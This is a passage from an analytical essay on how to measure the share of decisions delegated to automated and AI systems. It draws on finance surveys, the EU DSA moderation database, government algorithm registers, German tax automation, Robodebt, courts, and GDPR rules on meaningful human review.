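Surveys by companies that sell business software have similar problems. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 62% of UK leaders surveyed by Confluent said they used AI to make most of their decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion and someone who follows its advice blindly could both say this. Confluent sells software that supplies real-time data, and 91% of the leaders said they would be more confident in AI if it had such data. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, which could mean anything from wording a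 job advertisement to rejecting applicants.

### Autonomous systems in UK finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK finance, ask firms more precise questions. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms described their AI use cases, meaning separate applications such as fraud detection. They reported some automated decision-making in 55% of use cases. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions on its own, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, this means about 13% of all use cases were semi-autonomous. Only 2% of use cases were fully autonomous.

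Classifying AI use cases by how much of the decision they delegate is much better than asking managers whether they "use AI" for decisions. But the share of use cases that are fully autonomous can differ greatly from the share of decisions made autonomously. Suppose a bank has 50 AI applications, and only one (2%) is fully autonomous: a system that blocks suspicious card payments. If that system judges 10 million payments a day and the other 49 applications contribute to a total of 100,000 decisions a day, it makes 99% of the decisions that involve AI.

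The firms also rated the importance of each use case, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. They rated 62% of use cases as low importance and 16% as high. Combining the answers to both questions would show how many highly important systems are fully autonomous, which would be closer to a weighted decision share than either answer alone.

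In October, the regulators published a successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the sample and questions had changed. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

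Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The figure is not directly comparable with the same figure from 2024, because the earlier survey counted use cases and the later one counted firms. If every firm had 50 AI systems and one of them was fully autonomous, the share would be 2% of systems but 100% of firms. The size of the two firms also matters, because the ten largest users accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the most important ones, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

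Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even when the question included planned deployments. This finding is more informative because it covers specific actions, so a later survey could show whether firms had delegated them.

Firms chose whether to take part in the survey, as Berchem (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* while it was open. Those most interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. Other surveys of the industry have produced very different results. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that Finastra, which sells software to banks, found AI in 99% of UK financial firms. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that an Academy of Finance survey in Hong Kong found 13% of financial institutions using agentic AI, compared with 80% with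 agents in the UK survey. Hong Kong's banks may be more cautious, but such a large gap suggests that the two surveys also reached different kinds of firm or defined agents differently.

The UK survey also shows that firms depend on outside suppliers, largely regardless of how much autonomy AI agents have. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the most important AI systems, and 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts to control the risks of such systems. Lewis Silkin adds that many firms described their cloud suppliers as critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. A bank that requires a person to approve every AI recommendation could still be unable to operate for long without the AI system.

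### Trading, credit and hiring

Estimates of automated trading depend heavily on what counts as AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times. But conventional software has handled much of the world's trading for well over a decade.

In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority estimated how much trading in EU shares came from high-frequency traders, whose programs can place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. These traders accounted for 24% of the value traded if the regulator counted only specialist firms, and 43% if it counted everyone who changed or cancelled orders fast enough. Their share of orders was higher, at 58% and 76%, because fast traders cancel so many of them. These estimates are too old to describe today's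 markets, but any new one would still depend on who counts as a high-frequency trader and whether it measures trades or orders.

In much automated trading, a person chooses what to buy or sell and software chooses when. The choice of timing can have large effects. On 6 May 2010, a US fund manager used a program to sell $4.1 billion of share-index futures. It was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes. US regulators concluded that this sale helped to cause that day's "flash crash", when share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes. If the unit of measurement is the decision to sell, this sale counts as a human decision.

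Programs can also cause harm together that none would cause alone. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined how markets could become more volatile if many agents respond to similar information. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs that never communicated gradually arrived at something like price manipulation by responding to one another's trades. AI's share of decisions wouldn't reflect either danger, because it would be the same whether 100 programs acted independently or all sold at once.

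Lenders have used statistical scores for decades, and some disclose what share of their loans they make without human involvement. Upstart, a US lending platform, has reported around 90% in recent years. This share counts only completed loans, so it leaves out rejected applicants, who have the most reason to want a person to examine their case.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender, which makes 200 loans, 180 of them automatically. Its automated share of loans is 90%. But software decided 18% of the 1,000 applications if staff examined all 800 that were rejected, and 98% if software rejected them all.

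The Irish Times reports that only five in 100 job applications reached an interview, according to a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. The newspaper adds that AI filters now reject the vast majority of applications, but it gives no percentage. The survey therefore implies that software rejects at most 95% of applications before an interview, and the real share could be much lower.

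In the same survey, about 41% of respondents already used AI to interview candidates, and Greenhouse expected this to reach 63% within a year. But 49% said they were adding human input at an earlier stage to monitor AI's decisions.

### A public record of moderation decisions

The European Union comes closer to counting decisions. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a "statement of reasons" when they restrict content, for example by removing a post or hiding a product. The platforms must also send these statements to a public database, which the European Commission has maintained since September 2023. In each statement, the platform marks whether it detected the content automatically and whether its decision was fully, partially or not automated.

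In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. This is an average of about 245 decisions a second, of which platforms marked 105, or 43%, as fully automated.

A few platforms supply most of the statements, so the 43% is weighted toward them. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent compilation of the data, notes that Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. At 200 million a month, these removals would make up nearly a third of the database. If Google changed how it labelled them, the automated share of the database could move by more than 30 percentage points.

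Labels also vary between companies that do similar work. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the database with the separate transparency reports that the eight largest social media platforms published for the second half of 2025. The last two columns of the table should match, because both count actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions.

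| Platform | Decisions as labelled in the database | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | 169 million | 259 million |
| Pinterest | 99% partially automated | 169 million | 184 million |
| Facebook | none fully automated | 184 million | 172 million |
| Instagram | none fully automated | 53 million | 56 million |
| X | almost none automated | none | 21 million |

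Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made most of them on the day the content appeared. X sends the database only decisions about illegal content, so the 21 million actions it took under its own rules are missing. YouTube reported 30 million actions under its own rules outside advertising but sent fewer than 200,000 to the database.

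These labeling choices have a large effect on the overall share of decisions reported as fully automated. The eight platforms sent 630 million statements in the half-year, and TikTok's fully automated decisions alone account for about 24% of them. Pinterest's transparency report describes its moderation as very largely automated. If Pinterest had labeled the same decisions "fully automated" in the database, the share for the eight platforms would have been about 27 points higher.

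Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a decision. If a moderator bans one image and software then removes 1,000 copies, a platform could reasonably report one human decision and 1,000 automated ones, or 1,001 partially automated ones. The fully automated share is 99.9% under the first method and zero under the second.

The European Commission has tried to make the data more consistent. According to its *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, the reports and the database now share categories, so researchers can check one against the other. The first checks found that many of the old problems remained. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) had examined the database soon after its launch, and Trujillo and colleagues cite their work as evidence that platforms were already understating automation in it.

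The database would leave out decisions to do nothing even if every label were correct. Facebook reports a recall of 52% for its automated moderation, which normally means that the software catches about half of the content it should. The other half has no statement of reasons. The database also doesn't cover the ranking of posts, which can hide a post from nearly everyone without a formal restriction. "Automated" includes simple tools, such as a filter that recognises known images, so the 43% is not AI's share of moderation.

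Despite these problems, the database is more useful than a survey because outsiders can download the individual records and find the inconsistencies. Nobody can do that with the layoff decisions in the ResumeTemplates survey. A similar database for credit or hiring would need a statement for every application, including the successful ones, and a clear rule for how much human involvement makes a decision only partially automated.

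### Major decisions and unsupervised spending

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders about what they let AI agents do. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. EY's examples are initiating financial transactions (21%) and signing contracts (19%).

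The 41% can be consistent with the 2% of UK financial firms with broadly autonomous agents, because EY surveyed only organisations that already used agents, and an agent can make a material decision without having broad autonomy. For example, an agent that approves suppliers' invoices of up to $10,000 might count towards the 41%, even though a bank might not describe it as broadly autonomous. Both figures are shares of organisations, so neither measures the share of decisions that agents make.

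EY's figures on control are more useful. Only 65% of organisations said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Delegating more doesn't necessarily mean having less control. Among the 6% of organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54% trusted agents with financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. Better control may make managers willing to delegate more, or organisations that delegate more may have to invest in control. EY's data don't show which explanation is right, and the organisations assessed themselves.

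Companies rarely disclose what fraction of their decisions AI makes. One of the few figures comes from internal Meta documents that NPR obtained. According to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*, Meta aimed to have AI carry out up to 90% of the reviews that check new features for possible harms. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said people would still assess novel and complex issues, so the remaining 10% might include most of the decisions that matter. The 90% figure was also only a target. Measuring AI's actual share would require knowing how many reviews it settled and who decided which ones were simple enough for it.

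Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. NJBIA's *Survey Finds 6 in 10 Companies Make AI the Scapegoat for Layoffs* reports that 59% of hiring managers surveyed admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. This is another survey by a careers website, but it is a good reason not to use press releases to count AI decisions.

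Securities filings could supply a better denominator. Listed US companies must report certain major events, such as a large acquisition or a chief executive's departure, usually within four business days. Researchers could draw a random sample of these events and ask the companies about AI's role in each, as Chan and colleagues suggest for high-stakes decisions at AI companies. Companies then couldn't choose which decisions to include, although they could still misreport AI's role in them.

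Unsupervised spending is easier to express as a number, since every payment has an amount, but measuring it requires a definition of supervision. No one approves individual direct debit payments, but a person chose the recipient and agreed to the terms. Online advertising is harder to classify because software buys most display ads through automated auctions, where a person sets the budget and the software decides how much to bid for each space. If these purchases count, unsupervised spending was already very large before anyone sold AI agents. A narrower definition would count only payments where AI chose the recipient or the amount and no person approved the purchase beforehand.

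Payment firms are starting to build systems that could identify some of this spending. Mastercard announced in 2025 that it would give registered agents their own payment credentials, which would let it distinguish their purchases from their owners'. That December, Visa said that it and its partners had completed hundreds of payments that agents had initiated. Visa handles more than 250 billion payments a year, so agents' share was then close to zero, though it has probably grown since. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports a forecast in an FCA review that agents will manage customers' money within agreed limits. Legal 500 reports that the FCA is working on a framework for agents' identity and authority, and that several companies testing products with the regulator are piloting agentic payments.

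Card data would still miss a lot of business spending, because companies often pay large suppliers' invoices by bank transfer. Payment records also don't show whether anyone approved the purchase. A shopper may tell an agent exactly which shoes to buy, or tell it to find a present for her brother and never look at what it chose. Both purchases would carry the agent's credentials. Telling them apart would require recording the instruction and any approval as well, which raises privacy problems.

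People also spend other people's money without asking each time. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, said in a November speech about AI agents that neither delegation nor the risk of a delegate pursuing the wrong aims was new, according to Legal 500. A company's unsupervised AI spending is therefore more informative when compared with the amount its junior staff could already spend alone. If a purchasing clerk could place orders of up to $1,000 without approval and an agent takes over the job with the same limit, the managers have given up no additional authority. But the agent might place 900 orders of $900 in an afternoon, which the clerk could not have done, and spend $810,000 before a manager sees the first invoice.

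## Automated decisions in government

Government inventories list the systems that public bodies use, while administrative statistics count the cases those bodies settle, sometimes with a separate figure for cases that no official handled. These two kinds of record can give opposite impressions of the same agency. Suppose a welfare agency has 20 AI tools that help staff search manuals and draft letters, and one old program that stops a payment whenever a claimant's reported income passes a limit. An AI inventory would list the 20 tools, none of which decides cases. If the program stops 80,000 payments a year and staff stop another 20,000, the agency's statistics would show that 80% of these decisions are automated, although the program that makes them doesn't use AI.

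### What the inventories count

US federal agencies must report their uses of AI every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which publishes a combined list. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the 14 April 2026 edition contains 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Of the 3,611, 1,818 were in pilot or full deployment. The rest, about half the list, were not yet in use or had been retired.

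Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. According to FedScoop, NASA's entries rose by about 2,260% to 425, which implies it listed 18 the year before. NASA alone accounts for about 22% of the government-wide increase. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the list, told FedScoop that better reporting and new uses had probably both raised the total. An entry also need not represent a single system. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has separate files for individual and consolidated use cases.

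The most useful entries in the inventory are those that agencies label "high-impact". GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists an OMB memo of April 2025 among the rules behind the inventory. The memo applies the label to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, which is close to a definition of a delegated consequential decision. But agencies differ widely in how they disclose these uses. FedScoop found that about 16% of the uses reported in 2024 fell into an earlier version of the category, which covered a slightly different group of applications, so a change in the share since then could come from the new definition alone.

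Gaps in the federal inventory are probably largest where the stakes are high. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department acknowledges its inventory is incomplete because the law restricts what it can share. Law enforcement makes up 62% of the department's deployed uses. The FBI's entries rose from 19 to 50 in a year, and nine of them are high-impact, including facial recognition. The federal inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

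The UK has a broader definition but a much shorter list. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers algorithmic tools, which include complex algorithms as well as AI, according to the government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Each record has a plain-language summary and a technical part for experts, according to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* notes that records also describe the role of trained staff where a tool speeds up decisions, but this description doesn't show how often staff disagree with the tool.

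In January 2025 the UK list had 33 records, which a parliamentary committee criticised as far too few. It has since grown to at least 125, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Departments had promised to publish records for every tool they had identified by March 2025, so much of the increase is overdue records for tools already in use. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, which run many of the services people deal with directly.

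The Dutch government created a public algorithm register after the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on a risk-scoring model. The register was not binding and lacked many algorithms, according to a motion in the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer. When the Dutch Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems and found only 5% of them, or about 22, in the register. The register's total was much higher because many entries come from municipalities or describe ordinary software.

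Dutch ministries later promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. One ministry wrote in another letter to the Tweede Kamer that it planned to add, by March 2026, every algorithm it considered "impactful" at that point. This leaves each ministry to judge how important its own systems are. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says smaller organisations lag behind because they have few staff to manage the technology they introduce.

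Under its AI Act, the EU plans a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess benefit claims. Suppliers will have to enter each system's purpose, a basic description of how it works and the countries where it is available. Public bodies will have to register their use of these systems. Police, migration and border systems will go into a section closed to the public. Like the other registers, the database will list systems but will not record how many cases each one settles. It will also omit programs that only carry out rules written by people, because the Act does not treat them as AI.

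A register's total is therefore a poor measure of delegation, and it can rise simply because officials have started to follow the reporting rules. The list is still useful because auditors can choose systems from it to examine. The Dutch Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed to meet its standards. If each record also included the number of cases the system handled that year and the number processed without an official, a register would provide something close to a count of decisions.

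### Tax returns that no official reads

Germany already publishes the share of income tax assessments that software issues with no official involved, called the *Autofallquote*, or automatic case rate. The Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025) gives the national rate as 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024. Growth in electronic filing, from 76.6% to 81.1% of income tax returns, made some of this increase possible. If software can settle only electronic returns, and had settled the same fraction of them in 2024 as in 2022, the 2024 rate would have been only 13.7%.

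When a taxpayer files a return, software looks for signs that the state might lose revenue, such as an unusual deduction. If it finds one, an official checks that point. If it finds none, the assessment can go out without any official having seen the return, according to the state audit office's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, 2021). The returns of high-risk taxpayers and a random sample are excluded from automatic processing, and officials examine them in full.

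The eastern state of Thuringia publishes enough detail to calculate its 2025 rate. The counts in the table come from the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*, and the combined figures and the shares in the third row are calculated from them. The second column covers people with income from business, self-employment, farming or rent.

| | Employees | Business, self-employed, farming, rent | Both groups |
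|---|---|---|---|
| All assessments | 541,857 | 280,520 | 822,377 |
| Fully automatic | 202,156 | 31,230 | 233,386 |
| Calculated share | 37.3% | 11.1% | 28.4% |
| Published share | about 38% | 12% | – |

The published shares are slightly higher than the calculated ones, so the ministry must be dividing by a somewhat smaller total than the one it reports. Other choices of denominator matter more. Thuringia's tax offices also dealt with about 55,000 company assessments and separate determinations of income, and including them would lower the combined share to 26.6%. The combined share also depends on the mix of taxpayers. If the two groups were the same size, it would be about 24%, even if each group's own share stayed the same.

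The automatic rate needs to be read alongside the number of cases, because officials can handle more cases even as the rate rises. In Baden-Württemberg, the rate rose from 12.61% in 2022 to 15.93% in 2024, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), while the total number of income tax cases grew from 4.12 million to 4.69 million. If the rate applies to all of these cases, officials handled about 3.6 million in 2022 and 3.9 million in 2024.

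The rate also counts every return that an official touches as a human decision. In Rhineland-Palatinate, Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Struktur der Steuerverwaltung* (2019) reported that software settled almost 7% of returns for the 2016 tax year by itself and officials fully examined 4%. In the remaining 89% or so, officials generally looked only at the points software had flagged. If software settled nine-tenths of each of those returns, the degree of delegation across all returns would be about 87% (7% plus nine-tenths of 89%), compared with the official rate of 7%. The nine-tenths is hypothetical, but the real figure may well be high, because the instructions are for staff to leave the rest of the return alone.

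Weighting by money would change the result again. The filter lets through returns that pose little risk to revenue, so automatic cases probably make up a smaller share of disputed tax than of all cases. Dividing the work this way is sensible if the filter works, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because German law allows the authorities to keep the filter's details secret so that taxpayers can't evade it.

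The random sample should help reveal errors the filter missed, because officials examine those returns in full. But Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) found that staff lacked rules for how thoroughly to examine cases, and that the national working groups that evaluate the filter relied mostly on this sample. The groups could therefore have been testing the filter against unreliable human checks. In Bavaria, Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) describes defects that persisted more than ten years after the system was introduced, and calls for better data.

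Human judgement also had problems. Officials in Rhineland-Palatinate sorted taxpayers into three risk classes, which influenced how closely the office would examine their next return. The auditors found that similar taxpayers ended up in different classes depending on who handled the file. Officials changed the class in only 5.4% of the cases due for review. The auditors recommended that software assign the classes instead. Automating this step further could make the treatment of taxpayers more equal, but it would also prevent officials from considering information missing from the data.

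Governments can automate decisions without AI. In November 2025, Baden-Württemberg's finance minister reportedly said that AI systems processed 18% of income tax returns. When opposition members of the state parliament asked for details, his ministry replied that 18% was the automatic case rate and that AI played no part in it. According to the ministry's answer, printed in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), tax staff used AI only to search for information and to summarise or translate public texts. An index of AI's share of decisions that used the minister's figure would have overstated the share for income tax returns by 18 percentage points.

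The Nordic countries show how much the definition of a decision affects international comparisons. In Norway, the tax authority fills in most people's returns with data from employers and banks, and treats a return as accepted if the taxpayer does nothing. A count of assessments that no official examined would probably be far higher there than in Germany, partly because the state has taken over the taxpayer's work as well as the official's. In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions on income tax, parental benefit and driving licence permits. It concluded that automation had made them more efficient but that agencies checked the results too little. Members of Norway's parliament have proposed that the welfare agency Nav give priority to automating simple cases, so that staff have more time for people with complicated needs (Stortinget, 2026). If that works, the automated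 share of decisions could rise while complicated cases get more human attention.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used computers to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, and in many cases to demand the money back. Unlike German tax software, which passes suspicious cases to an official, Robodebt's software treated a suspected overpayment as a debt unless the person could disprove it.

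Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals, so Robodebt divided annual pay by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, when she had no income. The program would assign her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. Previously, staff could settle such discrepancies by asking employers when people had worked. Under Robodebt, people had to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier.

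Before the scheme, staff carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year. At its height, the scheme began about 20,000 a week, so most were decisions the government had never had the staff to make. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

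An AI inventory would have missed Robodebt, because the scheme averaged annual income over 26 fortnights, a calculation that doesn't involve AI. A broader register of algorithms might have listed it once, just as it would list a chatbot that gives office opening hours. A count of automated decisions would have captured its scale, but treating that count as AI's share would have wrongly attributed the decisions to AI. Australia's current disclosure rules would not close this gap, because they require agencies to publish statements only about their use of AI. According to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), researchers found many of these statements hard to find or uninformative a year after they became mandatory.

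Ministers and senior officials chose the averaging rule and could have ended it at any time, so it would be hard to describe the scheme as a loss of control by humanity in general. Claimants lost influence, and so did the junior staff who used to check the facts. The number of debts raised without anyone checking the payslips, and the share that the government withdrew after a challenge, would have been better warnings than any measure of the software. The share withdrawn would still have understated the share of wrong debts, because many people paid debts they did not owe.

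### AI in drafting laws and regulations

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in making policy, and governments have begun to describe such a role openly. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to help write and review its laws, and said it expected this to make the process up to 70% faster. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that a presenter had told staff the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing.

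These percentages are expectations about speed and text. They have the same weakness as the share of code that AI writes, because the person who decides what a rule should require may write none of it. Ministers have long signed laws drafted by civil servants, and legislators have passed bills written by lobbyists. A minister who specifies a new speed limit and has Gemini write the legal wording has delegated little. But if she asks for a rule that improves road safety and adopts whatever Gemini proposes, the policy came from the model, even if her staff later rewrite every sentence.

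The time available for review can help distinguish these cases. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a US government tool that used AI to find regulations the administration could abolish. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. A large team could perhaps review that many carefully, so the pace doesn't prove that the tool decided. One employee told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places. Researchers could learn more from how many of its recommendations staff rejected and why.

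AI can also influence a law before anyone drafts it. In 2025 the Scottish government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool sorted the responses into themes, and the UK government said the results closely matched those of officials. Saving this labour could let governments consult more people. But if the tool leaves out an unusual objection, the minister may never learn of it, which is a form of the agenda control that Boudreaux warns about. Measuring the share of AI-written text in the final law would not capture this influence.

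A better indicator would be possible if drafters had to keep the instruction, the AI's first draft and the final version. Reviewers could then sample the rules and mark which substantive choices, such as who must comply or how large the fine is, first appeared in the AI's draft. They would still have to judge which of these choices the minister had examined and accepted.

### AI in courts

AI use in courts is hard to measure because judges rarely have to disclose it, even when they give written reasons for their decisions. Christopher McNall, a tax judge in the UK, did disclose in a 2025 ruling that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents, and he stressed that the decision was his. The case was a narrow dispute about access to documents, which he could decide without a hearing. His disclosure lets the parties object if they think the summary left something out.

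Most other known cases came to light because something went wrong. In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told a senator that members of their staff had used AI on orders the judges later withdrew because of errors. Both said the orders had gone out before the usual checks. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because it relied on cases that appeared not to exist. A lawyer for one side had drafted the order, and the appeals court suspected the use of AI. The trial judge had formally made the decision, but whoever checked the draft had evidently not looked up the citations.

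A count of known AI errors in court cases would be a misleading measure of AI's role in courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of cases involving invented citations and other AI errors. It had hundreds of entries by the end of 2025, mostly from lawyers and people representing themselves. The total depends on how often AI makes detectable mistakes and how carefully opponents look for them. If models stopped inventing cases, the count would fall even if judges relied on AI more. The database would also miss an AI summary that was accurate but gave too little weight to one side's argument.

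The indicator also needs a human baseline. Law clerks in the United States often draft opinions for judges, so judges already sign text they didn't write. But clerks usually work for one judge at a time, and their habits differ. If thousands of judges used the same model to summarise cases, one systematic bias could affect all of them. The share of judgments that relied on each model would therefore be worth measuring even if judges remained free to disagree with it.

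### Whether complex laws indicate a loss of control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, which researchers can do by counting words, exceptions or references from one law to another. These counts would need a long baseline, because legislation was already becoming more complex before language models could have written any of it. Daniel Katz and colleagues found in 2020 that federal legislation in both the United States and Germany had grown longer and more interconnected between 1994 and 2018.

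A rise since then could have several explanations. AI makes long laws easier to write, and officials may tolerate more exceptions if software can apply them. But AI can also explain a long law to a citizen who could not afford a lawyer. Laws might therefore become harder to understand unaided but easier to understand with a chatbot, in which case readers would depend on the chatbot's interpretation. Asking a random sample of people to work out their own entitlement, with and without AI, would test understanding more directly than counting words.

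Complicated rules have limited automation in Norway. In a letter to the Stortinget in January 2026, the minister responsible for Nav warned that such rules can keep the automated share of benefit cases too low and force the agency to process cases by hand. A committee is reviewing the country's social insurance law, partly so that people get correct decisions faster. Denmark has gone further. Since 2018, it has required ministries to consider whether new laws are simple and clear enough for computers to apply. Such reforms would lower an index of legislative complexity, which Kulveit and colleagues would count as a good sign, but they would also let software settle more cases without an official. Citizens might understand the rules better but find it harder to reach someone who can make an exception.

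## Testing whether human review changes outcomes

Many automated systems pass their output to a person who signs it before it takes effect, and statistics usually count the result as a human decision. The signature may be only nominal human review, in which a person formally approves the decision, whether or not they examine it. Human review is effective if the person examines the decision and would change it if it were wrong. An organisation can have a person sign every decision without knowing how much of that review is effective.

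### What counts as an automated decision in law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to.

The word "solely" suggests that having someone click "approve" would be an easy way around the rule. European regulators have tried to prevent this. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes European guidelines that require human oversight to be more than "a token gesture". According to the draft, reviewers need enough time, the authority to overrule the algorithm and, often, information that the algorithm lacks. For example,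 if an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, a reviewer could do little except agree unless they can also see the dentist's appointment in the worker's calendar.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A bank employee's signature therefore does not necessarily make the decision a human one. The ruling doesn't set a percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong.

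The rules are looser for software that only selects people for a check. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised on how Dutch tax and customs offices choose cases. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the authority accepts automated selection without a specific law if it leads only to enquiries and any consequences follow only after meaningful manual handling. Other conditions include a prior check for discrimination.

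The UK rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The law enforcement rules, in the Data Protection Act under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the general rules use the same test. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result, but in most cases an organisation no longer needs an exception to let software decide.

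The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight.

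These legal categories are a poor basis for a long statistical series because they change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Such a change could reduce the number of automated decisions counted as unlawful even if no organisation changed its practices.

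### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts if it flagged suspected fraud or if customers' ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

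The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has since stopped the practices. It has also appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

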